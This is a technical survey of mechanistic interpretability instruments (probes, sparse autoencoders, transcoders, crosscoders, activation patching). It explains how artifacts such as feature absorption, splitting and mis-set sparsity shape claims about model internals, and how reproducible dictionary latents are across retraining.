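# Instrument dependence of mechanistic claims in interpretability, and how to test for it

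## The instruments and the claims they support

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Training produces these computations by setting the network's many numerical weights, and researchers can read the result only through a further procedure, such as a classifier, a learned dictionary or an experiment that overwrites part of the computation. An instrument is any procedure that turns a network's internal numbers into a finding, including the procedure's own training data, its settings and the rules for picking out results. A finding sometimes appears with one instrument but not with another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places this problem ahead of all its other principles, saying that researchers should ask how much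 of an interpretation depends on the way they measured before they infer a mechanism.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Layers then update the vectors one after another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of layer $l$ on token $t$ as two steps:

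$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The attention heads $h$ bring in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Both steps add their output to the running vector, called the residual stream, so it is a sum of everything that earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each candidate next token. Any vector along the way is called an activation vector, or activation.

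Much early work read activations neuron by neuron, which was difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads have the same problem and that some representations may spread over several layers. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more properties, called features, than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, provided that few are active at once.

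Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie on two perpendicular neuron axes and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Whether or not there is superposition, it makes sense to look for directions in activation space. This search relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for the hypothesis for some concepts, but also evidence from some models that it does not hold for all concepts.

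The claim that a layer represents "this word begins with S" can serve as a test case for every instrument. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their prompts contain a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete in the same way. The researchers recorded the activation at the new word.

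### Probes and dictionaries

A linear probe takes activations $h$ with labels (begins with S, or does not) and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{begins with S}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

matches the labels, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It yields an accuracy on held-out words and the direction $w$. A $k$-sparse probe may use only $k$ neurons or dictionary entries. Since the researcher names the property beforehand, a probe cannot turn up a property that nobody thought of.

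A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its input is an activation $x$ and its training target is that same activation, which it must rebuild from a few learned directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

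$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder produces a long list $z$ of coefficients, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by its coefficient and adds the results. A coefficient and its column together are called a latent, and the full set of columns is called a feature dictionary. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, keeps the coefficients few and small. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ and the number of latents.

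The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients that stay active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK selection, $z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only its reconstruction term. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

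None of these variants reconstructs activations perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. No term in the loss refers to concepts, so whether a latent matches a feature of the model is a separate question for each latent, even though many papers call latents "features". Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510, in a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 latents, picks out words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses; 1 is perfect).

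A transcoder has nearly the same architecture and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

with $z$ again the list of coefficients. An SAE latent therefore describes the contents of an activation, while a transcoder latent stands in for a piece of computation. Dunefsky and colleagues exploit this to trace connections. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to a latent $j$ in a later layer is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder direction of $j$. The second factor is the same for every input. It is a fact about the transcoder, however, and holds for the model only as far as the transcoder approximates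 the MLP.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, rebuild the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell})$$

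and train on the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Swapping these latents in for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which for an 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. From it they draw attribution graphs, maps of the estimated influence of latents on one another and on the output for a single prompt. To make each graph match the original's output exactly, they add the leftover error back in as extra nodes and hold the attention patterns fixed. The graph consequently leaves out why the model attended where it did.

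The crosscoder is the most general of these dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, let one set of latents read from and write to several layers, or several models. To compare a base model with the chat model that developers fine-tuned from it, a researcher feeds in activations from both and trains the crosscoder to rebuild both:

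$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each latent has one coefficient $f_j$ and two directions. If its base direction has length zero, it looks like a concept that fine-tuning introduced.

### Patching, ablation and steering

The remaining instruments change an activation and measure what happens to the output. They need no training. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations, runs it on a second prompt and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. For the S example, a clean prompt could end in "short has the first letter:" and a corrupted one in "dog has the first letter:". A common measure, and the one that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends, is the logit difference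 $\Delta$, here the logit of "S" minus the logit of "D". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, expresses a patching effect of this sort as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_p - \Delta_0}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_0}$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is the logit difference in the clean run, $\Delta_0$ in the corrupted run and $\Delta_p$ in the corrupted run with the patch. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean logit difference, and a value of 0 means the patch did not change the corrupted one.

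*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of patching matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they suffice to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the original activations. If an answer requires two components together, denoising either one alone does not restore it, but noising either one breaks it. If each component suffices by itself, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one alone has no effect. Running only one of the two tests can therefore miss components of a circuit.

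Ablation replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the model. They generally prefer patching from a second prompt to either, mainly because the researcher can then change one property and hold others fixed, and also because ablation tends to push the network further from its normal range. Steering adds some multiple of a direction to the activation, to see whether behaviour moves the expected way. Both can act on single latents, and then the dictionary's reconstruction error becomes a nuisance. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give an edit that leaves this error in place:

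$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, $z$ the original coefficients and $z'$ the edited ones. Feeding the model the edited reconstruction alone would mix the effect of the edit with the damage from imperfect rebuilding.

### Five kinds of claim

The claim "Layer 3 represents that the word begins with S" can mean at least five things, and no single instrument can test all of them.

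| Claim | In the example | Instruments that can bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The activation at the word carries the information | Linear probe; dictionary latents checked against labels |
| Use | The model relies on it when it names the letter | Patching, ablation, steering |
| Place | It sits at layer 3, at the word's own token | Patching across layers and tokens; probes as a first guide |
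| Unit | "Begins with S" is one thing in the model and not several | SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders; $k$-sparse probes on their latents |
| Algorithm | Later layers read it and raise the logit of "S" | Attribution graphs, together with interventions on their links |

Presence is the easiest claim to establish and implies the least. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of the input linearly readable, so a probe can succeed on information that the trained model never uses. A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In their smallest example, two rare features share one dimension with opposite signs. The best linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, whereas a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare enough.

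Showing that a model uses a component requires an intervention. Damaging the component may hurt the answer, but even a clean effect doesn't establish what the component computes. Hu and colleagues therefore separate causal relevance from causal role.

The residual stream complicates claims about where a property originates, because whatever one layer writes stays in the running sum until a later layer cancels it. A property that is readable at layer 3, or that a patch at layer 3 restores, may come from layer 1.

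The evidence on units is probably the weakest of the five. A probe assumes a single direction. A dictionary yields candidate units, but more than one dictionary can fit the same activations, and retraining with another random seed changes some of the latents. A $k$-sparse probe offers a partial check, because if adding a second latent sharply improves the classifier, the dictionary has probably split the property in two.

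An algorithm claim needs the most evidence because it specifies what each part does and how the parts depend on one another. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model may reach the right output by mechanisms the original does not use. They therefore perturb latents' directions in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. The effects mostly match, with some deviations. Path patching, which lets a patch reach only one chosen later component, can test a single link without a dictionary. The top level of Shi and colleagues' six-level scale is an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

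### Three verdicts on a disputed finding

When two instruments disagree, the finding can be a model fact, an instrument artifact or an equivalent description.

A model fact holds under any adequate instrument, meaning one that can detect such an effect where it is known to exist. An instrument artifact comes from the instrument's objective, settings or selection rules. The S example contains a candidate for each. Latent 6510 does not activate on the word "short", which, taken alone, suggests that layer 3 fails to register the word's first letter. But the probe classifies the word correctly, and the model can spell it. Chanin and colleagues traced the discrepancy to latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" and whose direction has a small component along the probe's S direction. Ablating 1085 affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent, and this effect disappeared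 when they removed the S component from 1085.

The sparsity objective explains the gap. Reconstructing "short" with one latent that includes the S direction incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two latents, so training favours a general latent that fails to fire on some of the words it should cover. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. Latent 6510's failure to fire on "short" is therefore an artifact of the SAE. It appears to be a fact about the model that layer 3 carries the first letter of "short" in a form the model uses, although the ablation used the probe's direction, so the probe and ablation results are not fully independent.

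In a larger case, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and 3,176 latents appeared exclusive to the chat model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*). The penalty grows with the length of a latent's direction in each model, so training can shrink a weak base direction to zero even when the base model has the concept. A latent can also look exclusive to the chat model because other latents reconstruct its concept on the base side. Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly exclusive latent explained the base model's activations, and many did about as well as latents that the two models openly share. When they changed only the sparsity rule, training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same two models, it had almost no such latents.

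When two instruments give equivalent descriptions, neither is wrong. In a layer 0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words beginning with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. Another dictionary might have a single latent for both. There may be no true number of units, and Chanin and colleagues do not regard such splits as necessarily a problem, since either version can be the more useful one. Two descriptions are equivalent only if they reconstruct the activations equally well and predict the same results when a researcher intervenes.

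## Why the same activations fit more than one dictionary

The SAE objective scores a dictionary only on reconstruction error and sparsity. Sometimes two dictionaries score equally well on both, so they are equivalent descriptions, and the random seed determines which one training produces. In other cases, one dictionary has a lower loss even though another matches the model's features better. The lower-loss dictionary is then an artifact of the objective, and retraining will not expose it because every run minimises the same loss.

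### Absorption, worked through

Suppose a layer represents "begins with S" by a direction $a$ and "snake" by a direction $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Since "snake" begins with S, $b$ never occurs without $a$. The activation is $a+b$ for "snake", $a$ for any other S word, such as "sun", and zero for words that begin with other letters. Two different dictionaries reconstruct all of these activations exactly.

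| | Dictionary $\{a,\ b\}$ | Dictionary $\{a,\ (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients on "sun" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Coefficients on "snake" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| L1 cost on "snake" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Projection of "snake" onto $a$ | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the second set of coefficients. If the S latent's encoder direction is $a-b$, its value is 1 on "sun" and 0 on "snake". Sparsity therefore selects the second dictionary. The activation is the same in both columns, so a probe along $a$ still detects the first letter. The S latent's inactivity on "snake" is an example of feature absorption, which also caused latent 6510's failure on "short".

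The two dictionaries belong to a continuous family. For any number $t$,

$$a + b = (1+t)\,a + (b - t\,a),$$

so the directions $a$ and $b - ta$ rebuild "snake" exactly, provided that $t$ is at least $-1$ and no coefficient is negative. Setting $t=0$ gives the first dictionary and $t=-1$ the second. Reconstruction alone cannot pick a value. With directions of length 1, the L1 cost on "snake" is $1+t+\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which is lowest at $t=-1$. Chanin and colleagues prove the same point for a merged direction that keeps its full length, where the cost falls from 2 to 1. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so every $t$ above $-1$ ties, and full absorption helps only by freeing one of the $K$ places.

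Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this identity to show when absorption cannot happen. If the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, as in $a+3b$, then setting $t=-1$ requires a coefficient of $-2$ on $a$, which a ReLU cannot output. Absorption is therefore impossible if reconstruction must be exact.

Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, the strength of the general feature varied slightly between inputs. When both features were present at full strength, the general latent's value was 0.22 instead of 1, and when the general feature dropped to 0.75, the latent switched off. A weak activation can therefore mislead as much as a zero. The absorbing latent's direction may not reveal the absorption either. Latent 1085, which fired instead of 6510 on "short", has only about a fifth of 6510's cosine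 similarity with the S probe, but it fires about five times as strongly and so contributes a similar amount of the S direction. In the Gemma dictionaries, absorption became more frequent as width and sparsity increased.

### Splitting, and the wrong number of active latents

In feature splitting, one general latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, "maths" may become "algebra" and "geometry". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) models an idealised split in which every piece keeps the original direction but fires on its own share of the inputs. A piece with a share $s$ of the original's squared activation has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ to the original, so four equal pieces each score 0.5 despite having the same direction as the original. Any two pieces have a direction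 similarity of 1 but an activation similarity of 0. Latents can also have similar activations but different directions, and both mismatches can occur with exact reconstruction. Whether two dictionaries share a latent therefore depends on which similarity the researcher measures.

Peng and colleagues regard splitting as a middle stage in the growth of a dictionary. Suppose a "pet" feature has the more specific features "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has room for only one latent, the best choice is a blend that fires on all pets. If it has room for two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. A third latent lets the general feature return. They found this pattern for words beginning with "a" in dictionaries trained on Gemini text embeddings. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the best general latent detected at least 88% of the words in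 each of four subgroups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). With 2,048 latents, the best one detected only 24 to 39% in three of the subgroups, and with 131,072 it detected at least 93% in all four. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per input as the largest one, which suggests that the sparsity setting caused most of the dip.

Researchers usually treat this setting, called L0 (the average number of active latents), as a matter of taste. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that it has a correct value. They generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary made of the true features and held to the same L0. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum,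 so training moves away from it.

The SAE with the lower error gets it by mixing features. Each latent picks up a positive component of features that tend to occur with its own and a negative component of features that tend not to. For example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature. Too low an L0 affected every latent, while too high an L0 also causes mixing but leaves many latents correct. The usual comparison of SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity is unreliable because it would rank the true dictionary below a mixed one.

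Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking L0 with the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which can be computed without knowing the true L0. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 it indicated also gave the best sparse probing performance. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

Width has a similar effect. According to Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated ones, and here the reconstruction term is responsible. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when a single family latent is cheaper than separate ones. Let each of $k$ active children equal a shared parent direction plus its own residual of length $\alpha$, and let each active latent cost $\lambda$. Coding every child costs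 $\lambda k$. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the parent replaces its children, whereas in the S example the specific latent replaces the general one.

### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

These effects look like separate faults, but several of them follow from a single condition. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops the encoder and studies the best possible solutions of the L1 objective with non-negative coefficients. At any optimum, each latent $d$ must satisfy

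$$-\cos(\theta_d) \in \text{Conv}\left\{ \frac{\bar z^{(i)}}{|\min_j \bar z^{(j)}|} \;:\; z_d^{(i)} = 0 \right\}.$$

The left side lists the negative cosines between latent $d$'s direction and every direction in the dictionary. On the right, $\bar z^{(i)}$ lists the coefficients on input $i$ minus their averages, and the division is entry by entry. Conv is the convex hull, meaning all weighted averages of the resulting lists over the inputs on which $d$ is inactive. The scaled value of an inactive latent is always $-1$. For a pair of latents, the condition means that while one is off, the other must still vary over a wide enough range.

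Dictionary $\{a, b\}$ fails this test. Whenever the S latent is off, the snake latent is off too, so its range shrinks to the single value $-1$. Only identical directions would pass, but these two are perpendicular, so the left side is 0. In the absorbed dictionary, the S latent is off both on "snake" and on words with other initials, so the snake latent ranges from $-1$ to well above zero. The cosine is 0.71, so the left side is $-0.71$, which lies inside that range.

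An optimal L1 dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general latent and a specific latent that fires only when the general one does. Splitting avoids this overlap by replacing the general latent with mutually exclusive specific ones. Absorption also produces mutually exclusive categories, such as "words starting with S, except those with their own latent".

The features a dictionary leaves out also affect the latents it has. If it has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the dog latent in an optimal solution must include some of the labrador direction.

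Dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs, have a similar explanation. Earlier work on Gemma 2 found latents that were active on 10 to 50% of tokens and came in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell solves the case of a single varying quantity, in the limit of a weak penalty. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum uses two latents with opposite directions, because a latent with a non-negative coefficient can represent change in only one direction. The pairs in Gemma 2 disappeared when the SAE allowed negative coefficients, so two opposed latents are not evidence that the model has two concepts.

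Splitting also has no natural stopping point under the L1 objective. Any input that would otherwise need two different directions incurs a smaller L1 penalty when it has its own latent, as with "snake". A wide enough dictionary can therefore end up with one latent for every ray of data (every direction from the bias point in which data lies), except for inputs so close to the bias that they need no latent.

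Peng and colleagues reach a very different conclusion. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ fixed "atoms", that no small group of atom directions is close to redundant, and that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs in enough variety. Under these assumptions, no other equally well-behaved dictionary describes the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active latents on some input. In a second theorem, they show that even an undersized dictionary, trained with the right $K$, approximately recovers the most common atoms.

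The two results do not conflict, because their assumptions differ. Peng and colleagues do not penalize the size of coefficients, and their separation requirement excludes the nearly parallel latents that endless splitting would produce. Their theorem assumes that atoms exist, so it cannot establish that a model has them.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with web text. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, and increased with distance from layer 8. There were no pairwise violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent that responds to French loan words in English text fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a grammatical latent for "as"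 or "like" fired. This made it the parent of the grammatical latent, which it had not been in the training data.

Researchers can use this condition as a quick diagnostic. If pairs start to violate it on new data, the dictionary no longer fits that data, and labels from the training text may not carry over. A pass is weaker evidence, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell checked larger sets of latents only by sampling. A pass also doesn't show whether the model has hierarchies, because the objective removes strict parent-child pairs either way. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in a TopK dictionary with 131,072 latents and no L1 penalty.

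### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data determines its parameters. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt the idea to SAEs. Take two independent training runs on unlimited data, with encoders $f, f'$ and decoder matrices $D, D'$. The SAE is nearly identifiable if

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert_2 \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

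for small errors $\epsilon_z, \epsilon_D$ and almost every input $x$, where $\Pi$ may reorder the latents and flip their signs. Both the directions and the coefficients must agree.

This definition requires only that results be repeatable, whether or not they match the model's true features. An SAE that absorbed "begins with S" into "snake" on every run would satisfy it. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat identifiability as a minimum requirement.

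They name three obstacles. First, SAEs usually allow only non-negative coefficients, so their dictionaries contain many pairs of opposite directions, and the classical uniqueness theorems do not apply to such pairs. Second, different combinations of directions may be too similar to tell apart. If a dictionary contains $a$, $b$ and $c = (a+b)/\sqrt2$, for example, the activation $2a+b$ also equals $a+\sqrt2\,c$, and both versions are exact and use two latents. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that some dictionaries admit two equally accurate encoders that activate different latents, so two SAEs can agree on directions and still disagree on coefficients. Third, the usual encoder is a single linear map followed by a selection rule, which may be too simple to find the best coefficients even when the dictionary is known.

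Their remedy has one part for each obstacle. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. An extra training term pushes latents likely to be active together towards perpendicular directions. The encoder refines the coefficients in five steps. They prove that two runs agree more closely as the reconstruction error approaches zero, provided that the latents that occur together are nearly perpendicular and the data is varied enough.

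On synthetic data from a known dictionary, the full remedy made runs agree almost perfectly in the easier of two settings. The results for layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, were mixed:

| Variant | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with extra training term | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
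| The same with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Overlap is the share of latents active in at least one run that were active in both. Allowing negative coefficients helped most, and the five-step encoder, which rebuilt the activations best, had the least stable results. On DINOv2, an image model, the extra training term did raise the overlap, from 0.524 to 0.585, but the five-step encoder reduced it to 0.356. Sparse probe accuracy on Pythia barely differed across the four variants, ranging from 0.906 to 0.909.

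Nelson and colleagues attribute the five-step encoder's failure to optimisation difficulties. That is plausible, but the synthetic data came from a fixed list of directions, and real activations may not. If they don't, better optimisation might not make the runs agree.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve or surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) found curved arrangements in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, colours, temperatures and ages, among others. Moving an activation from the centre for one value towards the centre for the next changed the model's output smoothly, so the arrangement affects behaviour. They call these shapes manifolds and model an activation as a sum of points, one from each active manifold.

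A circle shows why this produces ties. Suppose hue lies evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents along $u$, $v$, $-u$ and $-v$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular in the plane of the circle, reconstruct every hue exactly, with an average L1 penalty of $4/\pi$, or about 1.27. Rotating all four directions by the same angle changes neither the error nor the average penalty. Adding more latents around the circle lowers the penalty, but the whole set can still be rotated in the same way. One training run may therefore produce a "reddish orange" latent and another an "orange" latent, even though both dictionaries fit the activations equally well and score the same on the objective.

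Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of it. Dilution lies between these, with many overlapping latents and no compact group. They trained five kinds of SAE on the Llama activations and measured how many latents it took to rebuild each manifold. The explained variance levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others represented the decade.

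The labels on such latents can be accurate and still miss the concept, because only the group as a whole describes the curve. Steering with one latent may push the activation off the curve, which could explain why such interventions are often unreliable. To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents fire together or exclude one another. This recovered the groups for temperature and colour, while comparing the similarity of decoder directions did not separate known groups. They regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the signal less clear.

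### Defect or mismatch

Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs reveal different mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct", but Bhalla and colleagues say that different runs may yield "different but equally valid decompositions". Each view fits some of the cases.

Absorption is a defect because the SAE loses a feature on some inputs even when, as in the "snake" example, the features are straight, perpendicular directions, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. The two dictionaries are also not equivalent descriptions, because an intervention can decide between them. Deleting the S latent should affect how the model spells "snake" according to the dictionary without absorption, but not according to the absorbed one. The mixing caused by setting L0 too low is also a defect, because it occurs with straight features and a better setting removes it.

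Curvature better explains why several dictionaries fit equally well. The rotated dictionaries for the hue circle span the same plane and reconstruct the same points, and no experiment on the model could favour one over another. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a synthetic model, where SAEs reliably recovered a shared subspace but divided it into different latents with each seed.

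Peng and colleagues argue that curved shapes don't require curved units. They show that correlations between the activations of straight atoms can produce a manifold, and that small sets of latents recover the shapes for dates and colour codes. If that holds generally, larger dictionaries with the right sparsity should converge on one set of directions. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-latent dictionaries did have a match in every larger one. But their evidence comes from models that turn a whole text into one vector, whereas Bhalla and colleagues studied the residual stream of a language model, so the disagreement remains open.

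Until someone settles this question, claims about a subspace are safer than claims about a latent. Both dictionaries in the "snake" example span the plane of $a$ and $b$, and every turned dictionary spans the plane of the hue circle. But a claim that a concept is absent because its latent is inactive can depend on which dictionary is used.

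## What changes when a dictionary is retrained or resized

If several dictionaries fit the same activations, a second training run should produce some different latents. Several teams have measured what share of latents reappear, usually after changing only the random seed, the number of latents, or the number that may be active at once. Their figures range from 30% to more than 90%, partly because the teams counted differently.

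### Matching latents between two dictionaries

Shuffling an SAE's latents does not change its output, so latent 6510 in one SAE has no connection with latent 6510 in another. Comparing two SAEs therefore starts with pairing their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones).

Researchers often accept a pair as a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Chance almost never produces a similarity this high, because two random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small usually have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero. But at 0.7, each direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length, so two matched latents can still differ a good deal.

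The best-match rule matches each latent in dictionary A to the most similar latent in dictionary B, even if that latent already has a match. The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose A has separate latents for lowercase and capital L, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.75 to a single "letter L" latent in B. The best-match rule matches both to that latent. The Hungarian algorithm matches only the lowercase latent to it and must pair the capital latent with a different one, perhaps an unrelated latent with a similarity of 0.1, so the capital latent counts as missing.

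So far the choice of matching rule has mattered little in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found nearly the same share of matches with either rule. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, of the latents matched by at least one rule, 97.8% were matched by both.

Gerasimov and colleagues also define a reappearance rate for each latent. They train one anchor dictionary and $N$ others that differ only in the seed, and compute

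$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)},\, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

where $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor and $d_j^{(k)}$ that of latent $j$ in retrained dictionary $k$. The average of $\hat p_i$ over all latents estimates the share of the dictionary that one retraining would reproduce. An average of 0.75 could mean that every latent returns three times out of four, or that three quarters of them always return and the rest never do. Only repeated runs can tell these apart.

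The dictionaries also have to be independent. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used the public Gemma Scope SAEs to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

### The same settings with a new seed

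Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. The training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. To match latents between SAEs, they ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as matched only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. 42% of latents passed this strict test, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B.

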